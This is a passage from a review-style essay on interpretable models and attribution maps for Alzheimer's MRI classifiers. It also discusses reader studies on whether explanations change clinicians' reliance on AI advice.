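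Part of the argument is that post-hoc explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation reproduced everything the model computes, nobody would need the original model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in a tenth of cases, and the user can't tell which. This argument applies best to explanations that are simplified models, such as LIME. An attribution map isn't meant to replace the classifier, and a gradient can describe exactly how the classifier's output responds to very small changes in the scan.

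Rudin's other objection, which is more damaging to attribution maps, is that they show which parts of an image a network uses but not how it uses them. In Rudin's example, the maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look almost the same on one photograph. Brain maps that leave out the sign of each attribution have the same weakness.

Rudin also calls it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. Her argument is strongest for data that already consist of meaningful measurements. For images, she accepts that deep learning has brought major gains, but argues that designers can build in some interpretability without losing accuracy. A brain-scan classifier can use either kind of data, because software can reduce a scan to a list of regional volumes.

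The main objection to a model limited to brain volumes is that they leave out other information in the scan. *PIPNet3D* (De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024) points out that deep learning may find previously unidentified signs of Alzheimer's. If those signs improve diagnosis, a network that uses the whole scan should outperform a model limited to volumes.

### Simple models against whole-scan networks

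Petersen, Feragen and colleagues (2022), in *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging*, compared a simple logistic regression with a 3D CNN on ADNI data. Logistic regression adds up weighted measurements and converts the sum into a probability. Theirs used four inputs: age, head size, and the volumes of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that the disease affects early. The CNN had 337,000 adjustable parameters and used the whole skull-stripped scan. The regression was significantly more accurate on average.

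The regression was also more stable than the CNN when Petersen and colleagues varied the share of women in the training data from none to all. Its performance didn't change significantly. In the test on people with MCI, the CNN became more accurate for both sexes as the share of women rose.

The result is less certain than its very small p-values suggest, because the training sets overlapped and the main task had only five test sets of 100 people. Each CNN also had just 379 people for training and validation, and Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that larger datasets might change the outcome.

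*Comparative Study of Anatomical and Learned Features in AI Models* (Yu, Lopez Escoriza and colleagues, 2026) used more data and newer networks. It compared a linear model trained on 178 volumes, surface areas and thicknesses with a CNN and with vision transformers pretrained on nearly 70,000 scans. All were trained to diagnose Alzheimer's on data from 1,453 ADNI participants. One of the transformers, which had also been trained to outline brain regions, had the highest average AUC in seven of eight test cohorts, but its lead over the CNN and the linear model was statistically significant in only one. In a preliminary comparison on a small validation set, the linear model had an AUC of 0.887 for separating patients from healthy people, and the CNN had 0.867.

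The transformer led in seven of the eight cohorts, which hints at a small real advantage, but not one that would justify giving up a readable model. Yu and colleagues suggest that diagnosis from structural MRI may have reached its limit on public datasets of this size. Noisy labels could contribute, since no model can reliably predict a physician's mistakes.

The best support for the reply to Rudin comes from another task in the same study. When the models were trained on about 63,000 scans to estimate age, the best transformer had an average error of 2.54 years in the internal test. The linear model's error was one to two years larger than the transformers' but clearly smaller than the CNN's. This suggests that, with enough data, a network can extract information that 178 measurements miss. It is unknown whether any of that information would help diagnose Alzheimer's. The CNNs that Tinauer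 and colleagues trained on ordinary and black-and-white scans seem to have relied mostly on volume, which a volumetric model already measures, rather than on fine changes in the tissue.

### Volumes compared with age norms

A hippocampal volume means little without knowing what is normal for the patient. Shim and Baek (2026), in *Alzheimer's Disease Classification Using Population-Referenced Brain Volumetric Percentiles*, therefore compare each volume with those of 1,833 healthy people. Software measures 95 brain regions, and for each region *r* a regression predicts the volume expected for the person's age and sex. The percentile is

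*P*ᵣ = 100 · Φ((*V*ᵣ − expected *V*ᵣ) / σᵣ),

where *V*ᵣ is the measured volume, σᵣ the spread of healthy volumes around the prediction, and Φ the cumulative normal distribution. If the 72-year-old woman's hippocampus measured 2.4 cubic centimetres, and the norm for her age were 3.0 with a spread of 0.4, she would be at about the 7th percentile. A neurologist can read that number without any attribution method. Hospitals can already buy approved software that reports volumes, which the section on regulation covers.

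A logistic regression then combines the 95 percentiles. It had an AUC of 0.960 on ADNI test participants and 0.981 on 72 Koreans, although it missed nine of the 36 Korean patients.

All of this model's weights are public, but Shim and Baek misread some of them. In one passage, they write that a positive weight means a smaller region makes Alzheimer's more likely. A note to their list of weights says the opposite, and the formula supports the note. The hippocampus has a negative weight, so a smaller hippocampus raises the probability of Alzheimer's. A neurologist would expect this, but Shim and Baek call it counterintuitive. The right precentral gyrus, which controls movement, has one of the largest positive weights. They connect this with reduced activity there in Alzheimer's patients, but the weight means that a larger precentral gyrus makes the diagnosis more likely.

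A likely explanation is that the gyrus acts as a suppressor variable. The percentiles are adjusted for age and sex but not for head size. Unless preprocessing had already scaled the scans to a common head size, a person with a large head would tend to have high percentiles everywhere, including in a shrunken hippocampus. A region that the disease mostly spares can help the model correct for this. Chance may also play a part, since the left precentral gyrus has a small negative weight and the model's 95 weights were learned from only 110 patients. Petersen and colleagues included head size directly in their regression, probably to make the same correction.

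The measurements also depend on the software used. *Decoupling Parcellation from Classification* (Zou, Guo and Xi, 2026) compared FreeSurfer, the standard program for measuring brain regions, with two much faster programs. Classifiers trained on each program's output did about equally well, but diagnostic cut-offs set for FreeSurfer did not transfer reliably to the other two. A hospital that changed its measuring software could therefore change its diagnoses even if it kept the same classifier. The study's accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the classifiers detect Alzheimer's, because the healthy participants were 45 years old on average and the patients 76.

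### One contribution per region

Zhang and Tang (2026), in *RegionFM*, try to keep the detail of the scan and still produce a readable sum. They make one copy of the scan for each group of brain regions. In each copy, only that group keeps its original voxels, and the rest of the brain takes on the group's average brightness. A pretrained network turns each copy into a list of numbers, and a linear layer turns that list into a single contribution *s*ₖ. The score is

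*S* = *b* + Σₖ *s*ₖ,

where *b* is a constant. The contributions add up exactly to the score by design, so nobody has to estimate them afterwards.

Zhang and Tang tested three pretrained networks. These are the AUCs for the one that did best:

| Model | OASIS-1 | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| Whole scan, network retrained for the task | 0.760 | 0.938 |
| Whole scan, network left unchanged | 0.683 | 0.925 |
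| Sum over groups of regions | 0.730 | 0.848 |
| Sum over individual regions | 0.556 | 0.659 |

Zhang and Tang conclude that the grouped version approaches the performance of the retrained network. OASIS-1 provides little evidence either way, because it had only 226 participants and results varied widely between runs. On the larger NACC dataset, the grouped version lost 0.09, a considerable drop. Most of this loss came from splitting up the scan, since the unchanged network did nearly as well as the retrained one when given the whole scan.

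Each contribution may also depend on more than the region it is named after. The background stays the same in every copy and the rest of the brain is a uniform grey, so each copy still shows the outline of the whole brain. A contribution labelled "cerebellum" could partly reflect general shrinkage, or the edge left by skull-stripping. On OASIS-1, the cerebellum was among the three groups whose contributions differed most between impaired and healthy people. Running the network on copies that contain only the grey outline would show how much of each contribution comes from the named region.

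### Attention over slices

Attention models learn how much weight to give each part of the input. Lozupone, Bria and colleagues (2024), in *AXIAL*, apply a two-dimensional CNN to the slices of a scan and learn an importance for each slice. They do this in three directions and combine the results into a map of the whole brain. In simplified form, the class score is

*S* = Σₛ αₛ · *v*ₛ,

where αₛ is the attention weight of slice *s*, *v*ₛ is the evidence the network finds in it, and the weights add up to 1.

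AXIAL was 85.6% accurate at distinguishing patients from healthy people, and 72.5% accurate at predicting which people with MCI would progress. Its maps highlighted 17 brain regions, including the hippocampus and amygdala, while a competing method highlighted 88. The maps also highlighted the same areas when Lozupone and colleagues trained the model on different parts of the data. But a short list of plausible regions doesn't show that a map is faithful to how the model makes its diagnosis.

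An attention weight alone doesn't show how much a slice contributed to the score. If one slice has a weight of 0.8 and evidence of 0.1, it adds 0.08, while a second slice with a weight of 0.2 and evidence of 5 adds 1. The second slice supplies more than 90% of the score, yet a map of the weights would make the first four times as bright.

Combining slice weights from three directions can also mislead, because the resulting map is brightest where heavily weighted slices cross. If the important slices in all three directions pass through the hippocampus, the map highlights it, even if each network used something at the edge of the brain on those slices. The review *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis* rightly cautions that attention weights indicate association and are not causal anatomical explanations. These maps need deletion and weight-scrambling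 tests as much as any post-hoc map does.

### Prototypes

A prototype model bases its diagnosis on how closely a scan resembles typical parts of the training scans. In PIPNet3D, a 3D CNN produces hundreds of candidate patterns, or prototypes. For each prototype *m*, the model takes its strongest match anywhere in the scan as a presence score *p*ₘ between 0 and 1. The score for diagnosis *k* is Σₘ *p*ₘ*w*ₘₖ, where the weights *w*ₘₖ are never negative. Training pushes most weights to zero, and the five models that De Santi and colleagues trained kept only 4 to 11 prototypes each. For each prototype, a user sees the matching part of the patient's scan, the similar part of a training scan, and how much the match adds to the diagnosis score.

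De Santi and colleagues measured both accuracy and the quality of the explanation, which few studies do. On 550 ADNI scans, their prototype model had a balanced accuracy of 82%, which was not significantly different from the 80% of an ordinary CNN of the same design. The prototype model missed more patients, with a sensitivity of 76% against the CNN's 82%, but raised fewer false alarms.

Two radiologists then rated 35 prototypes. They judged 70% to be in a region that Alzheimer's typically affects, and 90% to show an appropriate pattern, meaning an abnormality in Alzheimer's prototypes and none in normal ones. They found the location plausible for 87% of the Alzheimer's prototypes but only 54% of the normal ones. In *Human-aligned Deep Learning* (2025), which tested an earlier prototype network on a task outside dementia, a radiologist similarly accepted about 88% of the malignant prototypes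 and 50% of the benign ones. These models have to find typical parts for the disease-free class too, although the absence of disease has none.

The radiologists also found that one prototype counted towards "normal" even though it showed widened ventricles, a sign of Alzheimer's. Removing the prototypes with inappropriate patterns left balanced accuracy at 82%. Being able to remove faulty prototypes is a clear advantage over post-hoc maps, which show developers a fault but don't identify a part of the model to remove.

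Simpler explanations may still reduce accuracy. Across the five models, those that used more prototypes per patient tended to have higher F1 scores (correlation 0.91), though five models are too few to establish a pattern. Adding prototypes for the patient's age did not improve predictions in *Patch-based Intuitive Multimodal Prototypes Network (PIMPNet) for Alzheimer's Disease classification* (De Santi, Schlötterer and colleagues, 2024).

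The ratings measure anatomical agreement, so they do not show what the network matched. The network compares patches using its own internal features, so two patches that look alike to a radiologist may match because of brightness or scanner noise. A unit deep in a CNN can also respond to tissue outside the box on the screen. Altering the image inside the box, and then outside it, would show which region affects the presence score.

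Some models have prototypes but don't use them to reach a diagnosis. The survey *Deep Prototype Learning* (2026) therefore classes these models as offering no prototype-based explanation.

### Concepts that carry hidden information

Concept models work more like a radiologist writing a report. The network first rates named features, such as "hippocampal shrinkage" or "widened ventricles", and a simple final layer calculates the diagnosis from those ratings alone. A doctor can check each rating against the scan and correct it. TCAV, by contrast, tests for a concept in a network that has already been trained.

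But a rating can carry more than its name suggests. Let *h* be the true degree of shrinkage, and let *q* be 1 for scans from a hospital that sends mostly patients and 0 for all others. A network trained to predict the diagnosis could output two closely related ratings,

*c*₁ = *h* + 0.1*q* and *c*₂ = *h* − 0.1*q*.

Both are within 0.1 of the truth, so a radiologist would probably accept them. If the final layer calculates 5.5*c*₁ − 4.5*c*₂, the result is *h* + *q*. The hospital now counts as much as the disease, although neither concept is about the hospital. The negative weight on a sign of shrinkage should raise suspicion, but people can find an anatomical explanation for almost any weight, as the percentile model shows. A better check is to replace the network's ratings with a radiologist's. If accuracy drops sharply even though the two sets of ratings nearly agree, the network's ratings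 probably contain information beyond the concepts.

### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a scan would have to change for the classifier to give a different diagnosis. It addresses part of Rudin's objection because it shows what kind of change matters, such as a thicker cortex or smaller ventricles, as well as where the evidence is. Running the classifier on the new image partially checks the explanation by showing whether the diagnosis changes.

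Oh, Yoon and Suk (2021), in *Learn-Explain-Reinforce*, train a generator to change a scan towards a target diagnosis. It takes in the scan and the target diagnosis and produces a map of changes, which is added to the scan to make a new image. The classifier checks whether the new image belongs to the target group, and a second network, the discriminator, checks whether it looks real. The same generator can move a scan towards normal, mild cognitive impairment (MCI) or Alzheimer's, so a user can also see the intermediate stage.

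The discriminator makes the images believable, but it can also make them less faithful to the classifier. Suppose the classifier uses only the hippocampus. If the training scans of patients show both a small hippocampus and large ventricles, the discriminator may score an image with only one of these changes as unrealistic. The generator then learns to widen the ventricles too. The resulting map depicts Alzheimer's disease well but wrongly implies that the classifier uses the ventricles. Undoing each change separately and running the classifier again would show that only the hippocampal change affects its output.

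Oh and colleagues also feed the maps back into training to direct the classifier's attention. This could strengthen the classifier's reliance on any shortcut the maps contain.

Deforming the patient's own scan avoids the need for a generator. Peters lays a grid of control points over the scan and moves them step by step until the diagnosis changes. With a classifier *f* that gives positive values for one diagnosis and negative values for the other, each step lowers

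sign(*f*(*x*)) · *f*(*T*(*x*)) + penalties,

where *T*(*x*) is the deformed scan. The penalties keep the movement small, prevent the tissue from folding over itself and confine the changes to the brain. The search takes about eight seconds per scan. Most of the deformation in healthy people's scans fell in the temporal lobes. Maps from four separately trained copies of the classifier had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 means identical.

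The penalties limit what such an image can show. A method that can only move tissue inside the brain can't show that a classifier relies on the skull, and will produce a plausible brain even when the classifier does. The four copies may also be similar partly because the deformations are smooth. When Peters allowed only one brain region to change at a time, the diagnosis seldom flipped. This suggests that the classifier combines evidence from several regions, although a small, smooth deformation may have been too weak to remove the evidence in one region.

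### Training that penalises relevance outside the brain

The last approach keeps the black-box network but trains it to produce better maps. Tinauer and colleagues proposed relevance-guided training for Alzheimer's classifiers in 2022. The network takes in the whole scan, and software computes an LRP map during training. In simplified form, training then minimises

classification error + λ · Σ |*R*ᵢ|,

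where the sum runs over the voxels outside the brain, *R*ᵢ is the relevance of voxel *i*, and λ sets how strongly the penalty counts. The output is an ordinary diagnosis with a map that stays mostly inside the brain.

The penalty raised accuracy by almost twelve percentage points on the iron-sensitive scans discussed earlier, so it evidently changed more than the appearance of the maps. But higher accuracy doesn't prove that the network no longer uses anything outside the brain.

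A network can reduce the penalty to zero and still use the cue. Suppose the score is *f* = max(0, 2*a* − *c*), where *a* is hippocampal shrinkage and *c* is a bright spot in the skull that is more common in scans of healthy people. For a patient with *a* = *c* = 1, the score is 1. LRP with β = 0 ignores negative evidence, so it assigns the whole score to the hippocampus and none to the skull. The penalty is therefore zero, even though removing the bright spot would double the score. The penalty would also miss a cue just inside the brain's edge, whether that cue raised or lowered the score.

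Once developers have trained a network to produce maps that look a certain way, the maps' appearance is no longer independent evidence about the network. Developers can test the network directly by swapping the skull and background between patients' and healthy people's scans while leaving each brain unchanged. If the diagnoses change, the network still depends on what lies outside the brain or on the brain's border, even if its maps look clean.

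## How explanations change clinicians' decisions, and the risks for patients

An attribution map affects patients mainly through what a clinician does after seeing it. The clinician can follow AI advice that is wrong (over-reliance) or reject advice that is right (under-reliance). An explanation that helps clinicians tell good advice from bad would reduce both errors, but one that is merely persuasive would reduce under-reliance and increase over-reliance. Researchers test which effect an explanation has in reader studies, where clinicians diagnose cases with the AI's prediction alone and with an explanation added. Some of the predictions must be wrong for the study to measure over-reliance.

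### Reader studies in dementia imaging

No published study appears to have tested clinicians this way with attribution maps that explain a deep network's Alzheimer's diagnoses from individual patients' MRI scans. The closest is a French medical thesis, Chagué's *Utilisation pratique de l'intelligence artificielle* (2019), which used routine hospital scans from 146 patients with late-onset Alzheimer's, early-onset Alzheimer's, depression or frontotemporal dementia (a group of diseases that mainly damage the frontal and temporal lobes). A linear classifier learned to separate four pairs of these diagnoses. For each pair, Chagué printed posters showing the brain regions where shrinkage pushed the classifier towards one diagnosis or the other.

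Two neuroradiologists and two trainees classified the scans unaided, then did so again within 12 weeks with the posters beside them. The table gives their balanced accuracy without and with the posters:

| Diagnoses to tell apart | Neuroradiologist 1 | Neuroradiologist 2 | Trainee 1 | Trainee 2 | Classifier alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late-onset Alzheimer's or depression | 0.70 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.70 | 0.74 → 0.84 | 0.71 → 0.68 | 0.72 |
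| Late-onset Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.77 → 0.77 | 0.62 → 0.69 | 0.77 → 0.80 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Early-onset Alzheimer's or frontotemporal dementia | 0.75 → 0.76 | 0.59 → 0.72 | 0.68 → 0.84 | 0.67 → 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Early-onset Alzheimer's or depression | 0.70 → 0.65 | 0.63 → 0.67 | 0.63 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.76 | 0.82 |

The overall improvement was statistically significant only for distinguishing early-onset Alzheimer's from frontotemporal dementia, where both trainees gained more than ten points. The journal version, *Radiological classification of dementia from anatomical MRI assisted by machine learning-derived maps*, concludes that the tool could become part of routine work. But the posters always came second, so some of the gain may be due to practice, although practice should have helped with the other three pairs too.

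The posters were also the same for every patient, and the radiologists didn't see the classifier's diagnoses, so the study couldn't measure over-reliance. The posters may not have been good teaching material. They linked shrinkage of the cerebellum to frontotemporal dementia, which surprised Chagué. A linear classifier's weight can also come from correcting for something else, as the precentral gyrus's weight probably did in the volumetric model described earlier, and a trainee could mistake such a weight for a sign of disease.

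StateViewer, the Mayo Clinic's PET tool, compares a patient's scan with a database of earlier cases and displays colour-coded brain maps. In a study, readers who used it had 3.3 times greater odds of a correct diagnosis. Mayo Clinic describes this as up to three times greater accuracy, but someone who was right half the time without the tool would be right about 77% of the time with it. According to *An FDG-PET-Based Machine Learning Framework* (2025), the readers only had to distinguish posterior cortical atrophy, a syndrome that mainly affects vision, from Lewy body dementia. The study compared the complete tool with the standard workflow, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the maps from that of the predictions.

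Two other dementia studies did not measure whether seeing attribution maps changes clinicians' diagnoses, for better or worse. *AI-based differential diagnosis of dementia etiologies on multimodal data* recruited 12 neurologists and 7 neuroradiologists and compared their confidence in each diagnosis with the model's probabilities. *A Feature-Augmented Explainable Artificial Intelligence Model for Diagnosing Alzheimer's Disease* asked experts whether they trusted explanations that included Grad-CAM maps. It reports a "100% trust score", although 20% of the experts reported full trust and the other 80% trusted the model conditionally.

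### Reports of brain volume

More reader studies have tested software that measures brain regions and compares them with norms for the patient's age. The software's reports describe the brain and don't explain a classifier's output, but the studies show how radiologists use measurements of brain shrinkage.

In *Artificial intelligence–based rapid brain volumetry substantially improves differential diagnosis in dementia*, Rudolph, Rueckel and colleagues (2024) gave seven radiologists the scans of 17 people with Alzheimer's, 18 with frontotemporal dementia and 20 healthy people. With brain volume reports, the AUC of the radiologists' combined judgement for Alzheimer's rose from 0.800 to 0.926. The general radiologists and trainees improved significantly, but the two neuroradiologists improved only slightly. The researchers excluded scans with strokes or more than mild white matter damage, which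 are common in older patients. The radiologists also always read the scans without the reports first.

Two other studies found no clear benefit. In *Impact of normative brain volume reports on the diagnosis of neurodegenerative dementia*, accuracy for Alzheimer's went from 0.71 to 0.77 for one rater and from 0.63 to 0.56 for the other, and neither change was significant. *Automatic MRI Volumetry Assisted Visual Assessment of the Medial Temporal Lobe* (Persson, Rhodius-Meester and colleagues, 2025) used a larger sample of 366 patients from a Norwegian memory clinic. Two neuroradiologists rated shrinkage of the medial temporal lobe from 0 to 4, each seeing the software's hippocampal percentile for about half the patients. Each radiologist read every patient's scan only once, so neither could remember it from an earlier reading.

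The radiologists' AUC for separating dementia from memory complaints without measurable decline was 0.76 without the percentile and 0.79 with it, not a significant difference. The percentile alone reached 0.85, significantly better than the radiologists did with it. The two radiologists seem to have relied on it too little, and Persson and colleagues suspect that long clinical experience made them less open to the software. Part of the gap may come from the five-step rating scale, which is coarser than a percentile.

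Persson and colleagues also point out that the studies differ on who benefits. Chagué's posters helped trainees, while the volume reports in *Automated quantitative MRI volumetry reports support diagnostic interpretation in dementia* (Pemberton, Goodkin and colleagues, 2021) mainly helped experienced radiologists. There were only a few readers at each level of experience, sometimes just two, so differences between individuals could easily produce this pattern.

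### When the advice is wrong

Researchers have studied over-reliance more directly with other kinds of images. The largest experiment, reported in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), used photographs of skin. It compared four kinds of AI output: a prediction with a confidence level, either alone or accompanied by a Grad-CAM map, similar images, or a written explanation from a large language model. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026, according to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*.

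In the first part, 623 people without medical training judged whether moles were cancerous. Each saw 12 images, and the AI was right about exactly ten. These are the changes in accuracy, in percentage points, after people saw the AI's output:

| Output | AI right | AI wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With Grad-CAM map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
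| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The outputs that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. The map changed little in either direction, while the written explanation was the most persuasive. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, *g* the gain when it is right and *h* the loss when it is wrong, the overall change is

*a* · *g* − (1 − *a*) · *h*.

The result is zero when *a* = *h* / (*g* + *h*), which is between 61% and 63% for all four outputs. If people kept reacting the same way, an AI less accurate than that would make them worse on average, with or without an explanation. The break-even point would be different for doctors reading brain scans, but low accuracy is a realistic concern. Accuracy at predicting who would progress from MCI to dementia was as low as 62% among the studies Wen and colleagues reviewed that had no detected leakage.

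In the second part, 153 primary care physicians named up to three possible skin diseases for each photograph. Without AI, their first answer was correct only 11.5% of the time. The prediction alone raised this by 25.8 percentage points and the written explanation by 17.7. *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians did best with the prediction alone. This is true of the averages, but with only about 38 physicians per type of output, the difference between the prediction alone and the written explanation was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.27).

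Wrong advice hardly changed the physicians' accuracy, and Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them. The physicians' low starting accuracy may also explain this, because a physician whose own answer is already wrong can't become less accurate by adopting the AI's wrong answer. Medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more often, which gives some support to the expertise explanation. Still, wrong advice could reduce accuracy much more among radiologists who usually diagnose correctly. The maps and the written explanations both significantly increased the physicians' confidence, but neither improved accuracy more than the prediction alone.

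### Whether maps help doctors catch errors

A mammogram study led by Filippo Pesapane of the European Institute of Oncology found a large benefit from attribution maps, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*. Six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with AI advice, and finally with AI advice and Grad-CAM maps, with at least a month between readings. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category on the scale radiologists use to rate suspicion of cancer.

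When the radiologists saw the altered advice before deciding, they followed it in 36.1% of cases without maps and 17.8% with them. When they made an initial judgement before seeing the advice, they changed a correct judgement to match the wrong advice in 33.9% of cases without maps and 17.2% with them. The drop was smaller after statistical adjustment. In the first situation, the adjusted odds of an error were an estimated 44% lower with maps, compared with 62% lower in the raw figures.

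This is the best evidence in favour of maps, but the design may have made the errors unusually easy to notice. The researchers altered the recommendation, while the maps presumably still came from the original model, so a radiologist could see a worrying recommendation beside a map with nothing suspicious in it. When a real classifier makes a mistake, its map is generated from that same mistaken output, and the two usually agree. In the Alzheimer's studies by Böhle and by Leonardsen, maps for wrong diagnoses often looked much like maps for correct ones. The radiologists also always saw the maps in the third reading, when they knew the images and the software better.

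In a larger trial in 2023, *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour and colleagues gave 457 hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians were 73.0% accurate unaided. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or 4.4 with image-based explanations. Predictions from deliberately biased models, one of which diagnosed pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over, lowered it by 11.3 points, or 9.1 with explanations, but the explanations didn't make a significant difference. This trial is closer to what a neurologist would face with a classifier that has learned a shortcut, because the errors came from a consistent bias that the explanations could in principle have exposed.

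A plausible map can also make a doctor more likely to accept the AI's answer. In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of breast imaging, the maps alone didn't significantly improve accuracy. But the radiologists reported that a plausible map, combined with a certainty of 70% to 80%, led them to revise their first decision. They treated the map's agreement with anatomy as evidence that the advice was right. This would be risky with an Alzheimer's classifier, because the map of a healthy person's scan may highlight the hippocampus just as convincingly.

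One proposed safeguard is to make doctors commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. Xu's group and Pesapane's both recommend something like this, but their results support it only modestly. In the mammogram study, radiologists erred nearly as often when they judged first. Xu and colleagues found more complete deference when physicians saw the AI's diagnosis first, especially among those who received written explanations, but final accuracy didn't differ significantly between the two orders. An initial diagnosis at least leaves a record of what the doctor thought, which would help a hospital measure over-reliance. It also bears on the legal duties of human oversight covered in the next section.

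### Rejecting correct advice

Under-reliance on AI can do more harm than over-reliance, though warnings about persuasive maps usually concern the latter. In *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*, Gaube, Jussupow and colleagues (2024) asked 125 radiologists, other physicians and medical trainees from ten countries to look for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. Each participant saw every scan in three separate sessions: without AI, with a prediction, and with a prediction and annotations on the scan.

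Rejecting correct advice harmed diagnostic performance more than following incorrect advice did. The annotations made such rejections less common and improved accuracy and confidence, particularly for difficult scans that contained a bleed. They didn't make reading faster. Morton reports in *AI advice on x-rays improves interpretation among nonexperts* that an earlier chest X-ray study led by Gaube found a significant benefit from annotations among emergency and internal medicine physicians, but not among radiologists.

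Whether clinicians make more errors of under-reliance or over-reliance depends on how accurate the AI is. If an AI were right 90% of the time, and a clinician wrongly rejected 10% of its good advice and followed half of its bad advice, then 1,000 cases would include 90 errors of under-reliance and 50 of over-reliance. If the AI were right only 70% of the time, the same clinician would make 70 errors of under-reliance and 150 of over-reliance. Results from accurate software on head CTs therefore can't show that Alzheimer's classifiers need more persuasive explanations.

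A clinician who rejects the AI's advice whenever its map looks odd could also reject a lot of good advice. In *Reporting radiographers' interaction with Artificial Intelligence*, radiographers trained to interpret X-rays disagreed with the AI's maps 45.8% of the time and agreed perfectly 22.2% of the time. A diagnosis can be right even when an expert disagrees with the map, because the classifier may have used evidence that the expert wouldn't.

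### Differences between clinicians

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) asked ten clinicians to estimate fetal age from 65 ultrasound images. Their average error fell from 23.5 days unaided to 15.7 days when they saw the model's predictions. Adding explanations that compared parts of the image with earlier cases reduced it to 14.3 days, but this further reduction was not statistically significant. The model's own average error was only 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better on average by accepting its predictions. These averages can hide opposite effects on different clinicians.

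Some participants got worse with the explanations. With explanations, one clinician's agreement with the model rose from 49% to 98%, while another's fell from 97% to 69%. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit. Clinicians who said afterwards that the explanations had helped tended to have improved, but this finding is tentative because there were ten participants.

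Nicolson and colleagues define appropriate reliance as following the model when its estimate is better than the clinician's and ignoring it when its estimate is worse. The share of appropriate decisions was 65.8% with predictions alone and 69.2% with explanations, again not a significant change. This measure is more useful than asking whether clinicians trust the model, because more trust helps only when the model's estimates are better than theirs.

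Many studies of explanations measure clinicians' trust. *How Explainable Artificial Intelligence Can Increase or Decrease Clinicians' Trust in AI*, a systematic review, found that explanations were associated with more trust in four of seven medical imaging studies, with limited or unclear effects in the rest. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis*, a survey of 33 physicians by Wagner and Schlippe (2026), found that 88% agreed it was important for AI to explain its diagnosis, and that half trusted false diagnoses that came with explanations. In *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024) tested 28 clinicians on breast cancer cases and found that more detailed explanations didn't always improve trust or accuracy.

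### Why a bleed is easier to check than shrinkage

The head CT results may not apply to Alzheimer's disease because doctors have to check different things in the two kinds of explanation. Fresh blood is bright on a CT scan. If software draws a box around a suspected bleed, a radiologist can look inside the box and see whether there is blood, without knowing how the network works or whether the box is faithful to it. This makes a false alarm easy to dismiss, though the box does little to help with a bleed that the software missed.

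An attribution map that highlights the hippocampus gives the radiologist much less to check. Everyone has a hippocampus, so the radiologist has to judge whether this one is smaller than it should be for the person's age and head size. Mild shrinkage has no clear border and may be visible only in comparison with other brains. When Persson's two neuroradiologists rated the same 42 patients, their agreement on medial temporal shrinkage was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. That is reasonable agreement, but experts can still differ on whether a region is abnormal.

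The colour can make this judgement harder. It draws attention to a region where the doctor already expects disease, and it may cover the boundary the doctor needs to see. A volume percentile is easier to verify, because the radiologist can inspect the software's outline of the hippocampus and compare the volume with a norm.

One task in Alzheimer's care does resemble finding a bleed. Antibody treatment can cause amyloid-related imaging abnormalities (ARIA), the swelling and bleeding that doctors monitor with MRI. AuntMinnie's *AI improves accuracy of brain MRI for amyloid abnormality monitoring* describes a study in which 16 radiologists read scans from 199 trial patients with and without software for detecting ARIA. The software can point to a specific abnormality, which the radiologist can then confirm or reject.

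### Ghassemi's argument against explaining single cases

The best-known case against using these maps in patient care is *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), by Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam. Like Rudin, they object that a map shows where a model found evidence but not how the model used it. The doctor has to infer how, and will tend to assume that the model used the feature a doctor would use.

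The explanation can also be wrong, and a doctor looking at one patient can't tell when it is. The map therefore gives the doctor a second output to check without making the diagnosis any safer. Ghassemi and colleagues conclude that current explanation methods can't justify trust in an individual decision, though these methods may help developers study a model's general behaviour. The researchers call instead for "rigorous internal and external validation", meaning tests on new patients from the same hospitals and from elsewhere.

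Validation doesn't show which individual diagnoses are wrong. If a classifier is 85% accurate, the neurologist still needs to know whether this patient is one of the 15% it gets wrong. An attribution map doesn't usually show this either. A confidence score that researchers have checked against outcomes, or a classifier that gives no diagnosis for unusual scans, would address the problem more directly.

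Another reply to Ghassemi's argument is that explanations can help in practice, even if they have theoretical faults, and the mammogram and head CT studies both support this. The argument is weakest for annotations like those in the two studies, because the doctor can verify the finding without relying on the explanation to be faithful. It is much stronger for maps of diffuse shrinkage, where the doctor has to trust both the map and an interpretation of it.

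A third reply is that a map can expose a fault that validation missed, for instance by highlighting a hospital label. This is a good reason for developers and hospitals to examine maps before and after they install a classifier. The case for showing a doctor a map beside every diagnosis is weaker, because a shortcut spread over the whole scan wouldn't stand out. The 2026 review *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging* similarly treats maps as supporting information, not as proof that a model is safe.

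### Other diseases that shrink the hippocampus

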